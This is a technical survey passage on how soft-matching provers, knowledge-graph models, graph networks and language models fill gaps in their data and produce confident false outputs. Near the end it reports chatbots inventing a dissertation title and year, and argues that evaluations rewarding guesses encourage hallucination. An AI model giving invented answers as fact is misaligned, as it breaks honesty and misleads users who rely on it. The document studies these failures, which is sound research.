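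Training also pushes symbols apart by replacing names in known facts at random and teaching the prover to give the results a score of 0. For example, changing LocatedIn(EiffelTower, Paris) to LocatedIn(EiffelTower, Brussels) would separate the two cities. But in a knowledge base with 10,000 names, a random replacement for Paris is Brussels only about once in 10,000 attempts. Some corrupted facts may also be true, because training only checks that they are not in the knowledge base. It therefore treats missing facts as false, much as Reiter's closed-world assumption does, even though the prover's purpose is to find true facts that are missing.

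### Shortcuts in place of rules

The prover can learn rules as well as similarities. The designer supplies templates such as "relation 1 holds if relation 2 holds", and training should move the embeddings of these placeholder relations towards those of real ones. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, tested this on artificial data with a known rule built in. The prover recovered the rule in about half of the runs when it had one condition, but in only 2% to 4% when it had two. It still predicted facts fairly well, scoring 0.81 or more on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

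De Jong and Sha explain the failure with the rule that anyone who has a brother has a sibling. The prover can prove HasSibling(Emily) from HasBrother(Emily) in two ways: by filling in the template with the two relations, or by matching HasSibling directly with HasBrother. Because of the minimum and the best-proof rule, each training step changes only the weakest match in the best proof. If the direct match happens to start with the higher score, training keeps improving it and never updates the template.

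Having a brother implies having a sibling, but because similarity is symmetric, a prover that places HasBrother and HasSibling close together will also conclude that anyone with a sibling has a brother. This is false for someone who has only sisters. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes a stranger shortcut. Given that An is Bob's mother, the prover can show that Bob is An's child by learning that one relation is the inverse of the other, but it can also reach this true conclusion by matching "child" with "mother" and Bob with An.

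De Jong and Sha largely fixed the problem by letting training improve several proofs at once, including the best proof of each structural type. The prover then recovered rules with two conditions in 92% of runs. For rules with three conditions, the best result was 64%, and when the data contained two rules with two conditions each, the prover found 47% of them. Predicting facts well is therefore weak evidence that a prover has learned the right rules.

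### Four properties of soft unification

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, propose four properties that a soft unification score should have. The Neural Theorem Prover has only one of them.

They first require scores to be well defined, so that logically equivalent programs give the same score to every query. Suppose one program lists the colours white, grey and black and has the rule that every colour is the same as itself. Another program replaces the rule with three facts, Same(white, white), Same(grey, grey) and Same(black, black). White and grey have a similarity of 0.5, as do grey and black, while white and black have a similarity of 0.25. For the query Same(white, black), the first program compares white with black and gets 0.25. The second can also match the query with Same(grey, grey), which uses two similarities of 0.5. The score is their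 minimum, so the second program gives this false statement 0.5, twice the score it gets from the first.

Non-redundancy means that a detour through an extra symbol should never raise a proof's score. Suppose an alarm sounds after a landslide, and the only recorded event is an earthquake. If "landslide" and "earthquake" have a similarity of 0.5, the prover concludes with a score of 0.5 that the alarm sounds. Under two additional rules, a landslide warning sets off the alarm and an avalanche leads to an avalanche warning. If "avalanche" has a similarity of 0.7 to both other words, the prover can match "landslide" with "avalanche" and then "avalanche" with "earthquake". The lowest similarity in this indirect proof is 0.7, so it scores higher than the direct one.

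Maene and De Raedt also want similarity to be "connected", so that grey can lie between white and black, more similar to each than they are to one another. The Neural Theorem Prover allows this. But Maene and De Raedt prove that a system that scores proofs by the minimum cannot have both connected similarity and non-redundancy. For the detour through grey not to improve the score, the similarity of white and black would have to be at least 0.5, and grey would no longer lie between them.

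The remaining requirement is that training can improve every proof. De Jong and Sha found that the minimum and the best-proof rule prevent this.

### DeepSoftLog

Maene and De Raedt's system, DeepSoftLog, replaces these scoring rules with probabilities. It extends ProbLog, a language in which each fact has an independent probability of being true. Every combination of true and false facts is a possible world, and a query's score is the total probability of the worlds in which it follows. Suppose a landslide has probability 0.1, an earthquake has probability 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and calls if she hears it. The probability that she calls is (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × 0.5, or 0.14. If each proof were scored by its least probable fact and the query by its best proof, the score would be 0.2.

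DeepSoftLog treats a soft match as an uncertain fact, whereas DeepProbLog, a related system, uses neural networks to supply the probabilities of facts. DeepSoftLog multiplies the match scores within a proof, so the detour through "avalanche" scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just below the direct match. If similarity has the form exp(−distance), a detour never scores higher than the direct match, because it is never shorter. The Neural Theorem Prover's similarity already had this form, and the essential change is in how DeepSoftLog combines the scores. Grey can now lie between white and black, since 0.5 × 0.5 is exactly 0.25. Every proof adds to the total probability, so training can improve all of them.

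Maene and De Raedt's proof that equivalent programs get equal scores treats soft matches as ordinary uncertain facts, so it applies only if the programs are still equivalent after a programmer writes out each soft match as a condition. The two colour programs are not equivalent after this step, because the list of facts provides a separate route from white to black through grey. If the two routes are independent, DeepSoftLog's score would be 0.25 with the rule and about 0.44 with the list.

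DeepSoftLog scored 100, 97.7 and 97.9 on the three versions of the countries task. An earlier successor to the Neural Theorem Prover, described in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020), scored 100, 91.8 and 94.8. When Maene and De Raedt put the minimum and the best-proof rule back into DeepSoftLog, its score on the middle version fell to 23.7. This drop probably exaggerates the harm the two rules do, since the original prover also used them and scored 87.4. The original prover had trained for 100 passes through the data, while DeepSoftLog's settings specify six.

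Using probabilities also requires a lot of computation. An exact answer is often infeasible for large problems, and a common shortcut is to count only the best few proofs. Maene and De Raedt acknowledge that this shortcut can bring back the training problem.

DeepSoftLog would still place the Eiffel Tower in Brussels with a score of 0.8, because that proof contains only one soft match and so has no other scores to multiply. It treats 0.8 as the probability that the two names match, but there is no 80% chance that Paris and Brussels are the same city. Combining scores consistently can't correct this, because the 0.8 comes from the facts the two cities share.

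A programmer can avoid this error because embeddings are optional in DeepSoftLog. If relations have embeddings and cities do not, "is located in" can match "lies in" but Paris matches only itself. However, Brussels then no longer matches Bruxelles.

### Weak unification and NLProlog's cut-off

Logic programmers used similarity before neural provers existed. In 2002, Maria Sessa published a version of Prolog's proof procedure that accepts similar symbols as equal, a method known as weak unification. Bousi~Prolog, a later language in this tradition, typically relies on the user to specify the similarities. The user can give Paris and Brussels a similarity of 0, but 10,000 names form about 50 million pairs, so specifying every pair is practical only for small vocabularies. Research on similarity-based unification continues, for example in *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations*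 (2025).

NLProlog, a system by Weber and colleagues, applies weak unification to text. It turns a sentence such as "Socrates was born in Athens" into a triple of two names and the words that connect them. To calculate the similarity of two symbols, it takes the cosine of their embeddings, adds 1 and divides by 2, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The prover considers only pairs that score above a cut-off, which Weber and colleagues set at 0.5.

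That cut-off corresponds to a cosine of 0, the typical value for two unrelated random vectors, so it does little to exclude false matches. It is meant to keep the search manageable. Once NLProlog finds a proof, it raises the cut-off to that proof's score, because a proof with a weaker match cannot score higher.

Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog on multiple-choice questions whose answers usually require information from several documents. In the development data, it did better than two neural question-answering systems on four of five tasks and tied on the other. On the hidden test set for one of these tasks, which concerns drug interactions, its accuracy was only 29.3%, 18.5 percentage points below the better of the two. The researchers also removed parts of NLProlog to see what mattered, with the following results (accuracy in percent):

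| Task | Full system | Without rules | Without trained adjustment of name embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 65.8 | 64.3 | 37.1 |
| Publisher | 83.3 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 69.0 | 69.0 | 41.4 |
| Country | 77.8 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Record label | 79.5 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

The rules contributed less than the similarity of names on every task. In one proof, NLProlog concluded that the Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall is in Russia by matching the hall with Saint Petersburg. The answer is right, but a concert hall is not a city, and the same match would support many false statements about the hall. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and at least one neural system got right. In 49% of them, NLProlog had matched the wrong names. For example, it sometimes chose a record label because the label came from the same country as the artist.

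One result supports using explicit proofs. On questions for which all annotators agreed that the documents contained the answer, NLProlog was about 3 points more accurate than on the full set, while the neural systems were more than 3 points less accurate. Weber and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may make NLProlog less susceptible to accidental patterns in the text. Users can also see from a proof which match was wrong, which is less clear in the nearest-neighbour search for Bob's parent.

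### Soft matching with language models

Newer systems apply the same idea to whole sentences and to the output of language models. *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (Tarau, 2025) describes Softlog, in which a Prolog-style query can match any stored sentence within a set distance. Softlog records the distance of each match. Tarau calls such a match "good enough" and treats it as a hypothesis. *SoftReason* (2026) applies graded versions of "and" and "or" to tables of facts that a neural network extracts from images and other perceptual data.

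Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, combine soft matching with an exact solver. (An enthymeme is an argument that leaves out a premise or its conclusion.) Their system breaks sentences into small logical statements and gives two statements the same symbol if their similarity is above a threshold. "Tiger walk" and "tiger move" have a similarity of 0.85, so the solver can derive that a tiger is moving from the premise that it is walking. But the match is symmetric, so it would also support the invalid inference that a tiger is walking because it is moving.

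To catch opposites that have similar embeddings, Feng and Hunter add a separate model that checks for contradictions. It correctly identifies a contradiction between a tiger sleeping and a tiger walking. This check could also help with siblings such as Paris and Brussels, if the model classifies a tower being in both cities as a contradiction.

False matches still appear to be common. Feng and Hunter ran the system on 250 arguments from each of two datasets, without supplying the missing premise. It derived the conclusion in 49.6% of cases on one dataset and 27.6% on the other, although the stated premise was not supposed to be sufficient. Adding the dataset's missing premise raised these figures only to 52.0% and 29.2%. With three intermediate steps written by a language model, they rose to 71.6% and 56.0%, but the model had been given the conclusion when it wrote the steps. The solver is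 exact, so the errors must occur earlier, when the system translates the sentences or merges their symbols.

*Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) replaces the similarity threshold with a language model. When a proof requires two names to be equal, the model checks whether they are equal in the given context. In an example about the flavour of a drink, it accepts "Matcha Powder" as equal to "Matcha" but rejects "Strawberry". This method can separate siblings with similar embeddings, but each proof then depends on the model being right about every pair.

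## How fitted models fill gaps in their data

The provers in the previous section work from stored facts, so a user can at least look for the faulty match. Many other systems fit a function to known examples and answer from the function alone. The function returns a value for any input, even one unlike any of the examples. That value may be a correct prediction or an invention, and the model often contains no information to distinguish the two.

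### Knowledge-graph completion

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Most are missing facts, and knowledge-graph completion is the task of predicting them. A typical model learns an embedding for each person, place or thing (an "entity") and a vector or matrix for each relation, and combines these to score any triple. To complete (Paris, capital of, ?), it scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer and ranks them by score.

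Researchers usually test such a model by hiding known facts and recording each hidden answer's position in the sorted list. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by that position, so a model that always ranks the hidden answer first scores 1. If the hidden answers to three questions come 1st, 4th and 20th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.43.

Shah and Zadrozny, who ran the calculation on the biblical genealogy, also tested Domingos's embedded relations this way on FB15k-237, a standard benchmark with 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Their model stored each relation as a sum of tensor products and learned the entity vectors from 272,115 training facts instead of drawing them at random. Its MRR was 0.3068. The hidden answer ranked first for 22% of questions and in the top ten for 48%. For comparison, they cite an MRR of about 0.29 for TransE, an older and simpler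 model, and 0.478 for one of the best recent methods.

If someone extended the graph with the top answer to every question, about 78% of the additions would differ from the hidden fact. Some of them might still be true, because the test has no way to identify true facts that the graph lacks. Every question in the test has a right answer, as in the Neural Theorem Prover's countries task, so the MRR measures how well the model ranks the candidates, not whether it should have accepted any of them.

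Shah and Zadrozny's two-step test has a similar limitation. They looked for cases in which one relation links a to b, another links b to c, and a third links a directly to c. They removed the direct facts from the training data and had the model find c by multiplying a's vector by the matrices of the first two relations. On 1,000 such cases, the MRR was 0.3346, and the right answer ranked first 24% of the time. The model can therefore chain learned relations without direct examples, but the test doesn't show whether the chain justifies the conclusion. For example, inferring a person's nationality from the country of their birth city gives the wrong answer for many children of foreign parents. The benchmark contains only paths with a known direct fact at the end, so it wouldn't penalize the errors of a model that inferred everyone's nationality this way.

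Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth (2021), in *Ranking vs. Classifying*, built a version of FB15k-237 in which half the questions have no answer. They removed the right answers to some of these questions from the graph. Others make no sense, such as one asking for Albert Einstein's capital city. The models had to accept every candidate that scored above a threshold and reject the rest. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, and is 1 for a perfect model.

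TransE and ComplEx had the same MRR of 0.293 in this test. With one threshold for all relations, TransE had an F1 of 0.108 and ComplEx only 0.021. With a separate threshold for each relation, TransE rose to about 0.16 and ComplEx to about 0.19. The best standard model reached only 0.204. One nonsensical question was what has Meryl Streep as its currency. With a shared threshold, ComplEx accepted the US dollar and the euro as answers, and another model, ConvE, accepted six countries.

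The two measures differ because a ranking test compares scores only within each question, as *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) points out. A score of 0.6 can belong to the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another without affecting the MRR. This inconsistency between questions is acceptable if a person reviews the suggestions, but not if a program adds them to the graph automatically.

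### Low-rank patterns in unobserved cells

Recommendation systems fill gaps deliberately. A film service may have a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film, where most of the ratings are missing. A popular way to estimate them is to look for a table of low rank that agrees with the known ratings. The rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the table, where each entry in a simple pattern is a number for the user multiplied by a number for the film. If every user's ratings were the same list multiplied by a personal factor, the table would have rank 1.

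Wong (2025) argues in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* that language models fill gaps in much the same way, although nobody designed them to. For three-word sentences, a model's probabilities form a table with a row for each possible two-word beginning and a column for each possible third word. When a beginning occurs in the training data, training adjusts the probabilities in its entire row, including those of words that never follow it. But training never tests the probabilities in the rows of other beginnings. With 44 words there are 1,936 possible beginnings, and a dataset of 29 sentences covers at most 29 of them, so a model can fit those rows perfectly whatever probabilities it assigns in the others.

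In a companion paper, *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), Wong gives an example of five facts in which five subjects, a to e, each appear with a different relation, f to j, and the answer is always v. If we make a table of subjects and relations, with 1 for the five recorded pairs and 0 for the other 20, it has rank 5. But a model can reproduce all five facts by answering v to everything, which corresponds to a table of ones, with rank 1. The usual test of factual recall covers only recorded pairs, so this model gets a perfect score even though 20 of its 25 entries are wrong. Wong notes that researchers rarely test prompts such as "Malaysia born in" because there are too many nonsensical combinations to check.

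Wong counted such errors in very small language models. An "artifact" was a three-word combination that did not occur in the training data but whose last word the model predicted with a probability of at least 0.95. Across 400 random datasets, there were 5 to 20 times as many artifacts as training sentences. The datasets had no real regularities, so these confident predictions could be good generalizations only by luck.

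A second experiment trained 165 models of different sizes on the same 29 sentences. Smaller models produced more artifacts, which is consistent with the idea that having fewer parameters forces a model to use simpler patterns. But even the larger models produced more than ten times as many artifacts as there were training sentences, so a shortage of parameters can't fully explain them. The training method may contribute. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) reports that when gradient descent fills in a partly observed table by tensor factorization, it tends towards low-rank solutions.

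A language model also can't leave a row empty, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. The closest it can come, for a meaningless beginning, is to spread the probability thinly over many words. Wong's models instead put nearly all of it on a single word. Wong acknowledges that it is uncertain how far this result carries over to large models, since nobody can check every possible beginning in a realistic vocabulary.

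### Generalization and invention as one process

Wong uses a pair of examples to argue that useful generalizations and hallucinations can come from the same process. Suppose one model trains on "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese", and another trains on "Jack Jill siblings" and "Jane John siblings", meaning that each pair are siblings. The grids below show which first and second words the data combines with "cheese" on the left and "siblings" on the right:

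```
          eats   eat                 Jill   John
mouse      1      ?        Jack       1      ?
mice       ?      1        Jane       ?      1
```

With zeros in the missing cells, each grid has rank 2. A grid has rank 1 only if the product of its two known cells equals the product of its two missing ones. The missing cells must therefore multiply to 1, so neither can be 0. The simplest solution is to put 1 in both.

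On the left, the model therefore completes "mouse eat" and "mice eats" with "cheese". The grammar is wrong, but a user who typed those words would probably be satisfied with the answer. On the right, the model concludes that Jack and John are siblings, as are Jane and Jill. Nothing in the data supports this. Jack and John might be father and son, or strangers.

Wong claims that a model cannot distinguish artifacts that agree with an outside standard from those that do not. For a model trained only on these sentences, the claim follows from symmetry. Replacing each word in the first dataset with the corresponding word in the second makes the two datasets identical. Apart from random variation in training, a learner with no prior knowledge of the words must therefore treat the two datasets alike.

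A real language model has learned a great deal about mice, cheese and families before it sees any particular sentence. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether such knowledge makes a difference. They trained five existing language models further on facts about people with invented names. In one dataset, the models learned the city where each person lived, but the language spoken by only 20% of them. Each city was paired with its real-world language, so someone who lived in Paris spoke French. The researchers then asked the models which languages the other people spoke.

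Other datasets used invented associations. One paired cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. Others linked countries to programming languages, professions to colours, and sports to kinds of music. Each association had five pairs, and the models ranked the ten possible answers from 0 (most likely) to 9.

The correct language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13, depending on the model. For the invented associations, the answer that fitted the pattern had an average rank between 0.15 and 4.55. Every model did better on the real association than on any invented one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the real association's agreement with what the models had already learned. Prior knowledge can therefore separate some good generalizations from inventions, contrary to the strongest reading of Wong's claim.

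The separation was far from complete. Guessing at random among the five answers of the right kind would give an average rank of 2. The average was lower than 2 in 17 of the 20 tests with invented associations, and below 1 in ten of them. The models could learn an association from as few as four people per pair.

Whether these predictions were hallucinations depends on knowledge from outside the dataset. If the data lists a programming language for some residents of a country, and it is always Java, then guessing that the next resident also uses Java is statistically reasonable. Huang and colleagues call the guess a hallucination because living in a country doesn't cause anyone to use Java, but the examples contain no information about causes.

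Huang and colleagues also studied a much simpler transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They found that gradient descent favours weights with a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of a table's singular values and tends to be small when the rank is low. A small table illustrates the effect. Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris, but his language is missing:

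```
          lives in Paris   speaks French
Alice           1                1
Raul            1                x

nuclear norm = √((x − 1)² + 4)   for x ≤ 1
```

The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so a method that minimises it fills the gap with "speaks French". The calculation is the same if the second column is "codes in Java" instead. A method that minimised the sum of the squared entries would set x to 0 and generalise in neither case. The simple transformer's tendency to fill such gaps depended only on the share of people for whom the training data included both facts.

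More data can rule out particular artifacts. For example, adding the sentence "Jack John friends" would make the model less likely to call them siblings. Wong also suggests adding an "unsupported" marker and training the model to produce it after a sample of sentence beginnings that are absent from the data. But some of these absent combinations may be true, as with the Neural Theorem Prover's randomly altered facts, so the training could suppress useful generalizations along with inventions. Wong considers some artifacts unavoidable even with these measures, and Kalai and colleagues show by a different argument that training can produce errors even when the training data has none.

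### Graph networks and sound rules

One way to find out what a fitted model has learned is to look for logical rules it obeys. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) did this for a common kind of graph neural network in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*. The network represents each entity by a list of numbers that initially record its known properties. Each layer updates the list by adding up weighted numbers from the entity and its neighbours in the graph, with different weights for different relations. The network predicts a property if the corresponding number in the final list reaches a threshold. To predict relations between entities, Morris and colleagues treated pairs of entities as items in the graph.

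Morris and colleagues call a rule "sound" for a network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts everything that the rule derives. This is almost the reverse of soundness for a reasoner, which requires every conclusion to follow from the facts and rules. A network that predicted every possible fact would make every rule sound in this sense, even though most of its predictions would be unsupported. They call the rules "complete" for the network if the rules also derive everything that it predicts. Only then does each prediction follow from the rules and the input data.

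To give the networks a good chance of learning rules, the researchers added the consequences of known rules to existing knowledge graphs. Many of the rules were as simple as "if R holds between x and y, so does S". On one dataset made up largely of such consequences, the network was 99.66% accurate. But no Datalog rule was sound for it or for any other network trained in the ordinary way.

Negative weights cause this. Adding a fact to a Datalog program never removes a conclusion, but adding a neighbour with a negative weight lowers a network's score. Suppose that meeting a rule's condition adds 3 to the score, each neighbour of a certain type subtracts 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The network follows the rule with up to 25 such neighbours, but with 26 the score falls to 0.4 and the network no longer makes the prediction. A sound rule must hold on every dataset, so one such case shows that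 the rule is unsound. Morris and colleagues showed that for every property their ordinary networks could predict, it is possible to construct a dataset that pushes the score below the threshold in this way.

These constructed datasets may need a very large number of unusual neighbours, so the result doesn't imply frequent errors on ordinary data. It does mean the accuracy figure can't guarantee that the network will keep applying a rule as the graph grows. The accuracy test was also fairly easy, because its false facts were true facts with the relation replaced by a random one.

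Morris and colleagues then trained networks without negative weights by setting any that appeared to zero after each training step. Adding facts to the input can't lower such a network's scores. One can therefore check a rule by running the network on the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's conditions. If it predicts the conclusion there, it will still predict it when more facts are added. On the dataset where the earlier network had 99.66% accuracy, the restricted network had 99.67%, and 98% of the rules used to create the data were sound for it.

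The restriction is costly when rules have exceptions. For example, a library member may borrow a book unless they have an unpaid fine, so adding a record of a fine should remove a conclusion. Morris and colleagues tested a compromise on data that mixed rules of this kind with ordinary Datalog rules. After each round of training, they set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the network's outputs could no longer fall when someone added facts. The results were as follows:

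| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Datalog rules used in the data that were sound for the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 0 |
| Small weights removed, share above 0% | 79.5 | 0 |
| Small weights removed, share above 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| Small weights removed, share above 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| No negative weights | 66.9 | 52 |

Part of this loss of accuracy arises because plain Datalog can't express "unless". The restricted networks did better than the ordinary ones on three standard benchmarks that had no deliberately added exceptions. On one of them, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.9%, although the shortage of data for choosing the thresholds may have exaggerated the difference.

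*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) extends this work to networks that average their neighbours' numbers instead of adding them. Averaging creates its own problem even without negative weights. If an entity's only neighbour has a property, the average is 1, but adding 99 neighbours without the property lowers it to 0.01. The paper proves that any sound rule in a broad class reduces to simpler rules that mention only the entity's own properties and which relations it has, without details about particular neighbours.

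Some of the sound rules were sensible, such as one stating that research assistants are graduate students. But a network trained on data about universities had also learned the reverse, that all graduate students are research assistants. Another rule classed everything as a publication. On a benchmark taken, like FB15k-237, from Freebase, an average of 29 rules had no conditions, so the network predicted the relations in those rules for every pair of entities it considered.

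These rules are sound because the networks obey them, but they are false about the world. A developer can still use them to find errors that accuracy can hide. The networks without negative weights were 91.5% accurate on the university data. On a dataset built from rules such as "if R holds between x and y, it also holds between y and x", the networks were 100% accurate but had almost no sound rules. Morris and Horrocks encoded pairs of entities in a way that prevents rules that reverse the order from being sound for an averaging network.

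### Confidence far from the data

Fitted models also produce outputs for inputs beyond the range of their examples. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the network continues the same straight-line trend however far an input lies from the training data.

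Rocha and colleagues review a proof by Hein and colleagues that this can make a classifier arbitrarily confident far from its data. A classifier with two classes computes a score for each and turns the gap between them into a probability:

```
confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))
```

Suppose the gap is 2 at the edge of the training data and grows by 2 with each unit beyond it. The network's confidence is then 88% at the edge and 99.995% four units farther out. The network has no examples there, and its confidence rises only because the trend continues.

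Extending a linear trend beyond the data can be correct if the process behind the data is also linear there. For example, a ReLU network can learn the absolute value of x from examples on both sides of zero and predict it correctly at any distance. This fits the argument by Rocha and colleagues that a model must compute the process that generated its data to extrapolate reliably. But a network trained on x² between −3 and 3 continues at roughly 6x − 9 above 3, which gives about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.

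Other activation functions behave differently. With sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, the predictions in Rocha and colleagues' experiment flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also trained 15 networks of GELU units on x², and the predictions of 14 kept growing on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows on one side and approaches zero on the other. At x = 200, one of these 14 networks predicted about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

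Later work found that networks don't always become more extreme far from their data. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets in which the test inputs differed from the training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks tended towards a constant prediction, close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, this roughly matches how common each class was in training. If 70% of the training images showed cats, the classifier would label an unfamiliar image a cat with about 70% confidence.

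The difference depends partly on the type of network. Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which keep internal values within a limited range and so stop the scores from growing indefinitely. In networks with high-dimensional inputs, unfamiliar inputs can also weaken the internal signals until the output is little more than the network's built-in default. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim about diverging predictions to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization. They consider the constant prediction more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible average is less likely to arouse suspicion than a number obviously out of range.

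## Why language models answer when they do not know

Language models are also fitted functions, but unlike the networks in the previous section, they can reply "I don't know". They often fail to do so. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each invented a different title and gave a wrong year. Their 2025 paper attributes such answers to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing.

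### The "Is it valid?" problem

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is called a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful or false answers. The first explanation applies only to base models.

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given plausible text is valid or an error. Half of the texts to be judged come from the training data, which they assume is free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random with equal probability.

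A base model can act as this judge because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

```
error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ
```

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is how often the judge is wrong. |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and those texts' share of the training text.

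Suppose the only texts are 365 statements about one person's birthday, one for each date, and the model has no information about which is right. It gives each statement a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is right to reject the 364 false dates but wrong to reject the true one, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. It accepts no texts, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

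### Why the bound holds

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Above it, the judge's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Errors fill half of the judge's test and are equally likely, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model generates each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

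Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Training text makes up half of the test, so the share of training text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The total probability the model gives this region differs from that share by at most δ. Valid texts account for little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

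The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining gives a reason to expect this, because it penalises a model for giving real text a low probability. If a model put too little total probability on the texts above the threshold, it could reduce the penalty by scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest. Training should therefore keep δ small, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

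This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. The ignorant model in the birthday example satisfies it perfectly. It also differs from calibration in the usual sense because it compares the model with its training text. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's multiple-choice results for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning as evidence that base models are well calibrated in practice.

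### Facts without a pattern

The judge does well on spelling and grammar, which follow rules that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no such rules, because one person's birthday gives no information about another's. Kalai and colleagues study an idealised case in which each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know".

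If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, the model's probabilities can't depend on the right date, so we can treat that date as if it were picked at random after training. However the judge labels the 365 dates, it will be wrong half the time on average. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly half the share of questions that concern such people.

Nobody can observe that share directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it by counting the examples that occur exactly once in the data. When we remove a random example, the same item is missing from the rest only if it occurred once. The removed example is much like the next one we would draw, so the share of examples that occur once approximates the chance that the next example will be one we haven't seen.

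Suppose a collection mentions birthdays N times, and 20% of these mentions are the only one for the person concerned. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate on birthdays then satisfies:

```
error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

If δ is 0 and N is 100 million, this comes to 18.0%. With a million mentions, the bound falls to 7.7% because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound could not be much higher. A model that memorised every date in its data and guessed at random for everyone else would be calibrated, and with 100 million mentions its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

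The model that nearly achieves the bound remembers every one-off fact, so the result does not mean that models get such facts wrong. Its errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and the one-off mentions only indicate how common such people are. The 20% is also a share of mentions rather than people. If a collection mentions 200 people once and 20 celebrities 40 times each, 20% of its 1,000 mentions are one-offs, but 91% of the people appear only once.

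Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that writers asked about someone's birthday give the date 80% of the time and otherwise say they don't know. A model that imitates them will also give a date 80% of the time, but it may be guessing where the writers knew the answer.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training questions are distributed like the ones the model will face later. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the predicted relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

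Facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain every hallucination. Language models have often invented references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, such as personal websites, reference lists and conference announcements. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model of the data, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

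The bound covers such cases because a model poorly suited to a task also does poorly at classifying answers as right or wrong. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it has only "out of" to work from. It can't distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. Letter counting is a more recent example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

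### How a model can escape the bound

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound allows for this. Suppose the training text contains a person's birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. When the model is used as the judge, it accepts only "I don't know". The true date, which it rejects, makes up 40% of the judge's test, so twice the misclassification rate is 0.8. But the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, compared with 0.2 in the training text, so δ is also 0.8. The two terms cancel, and the bound falls slightly below zero.

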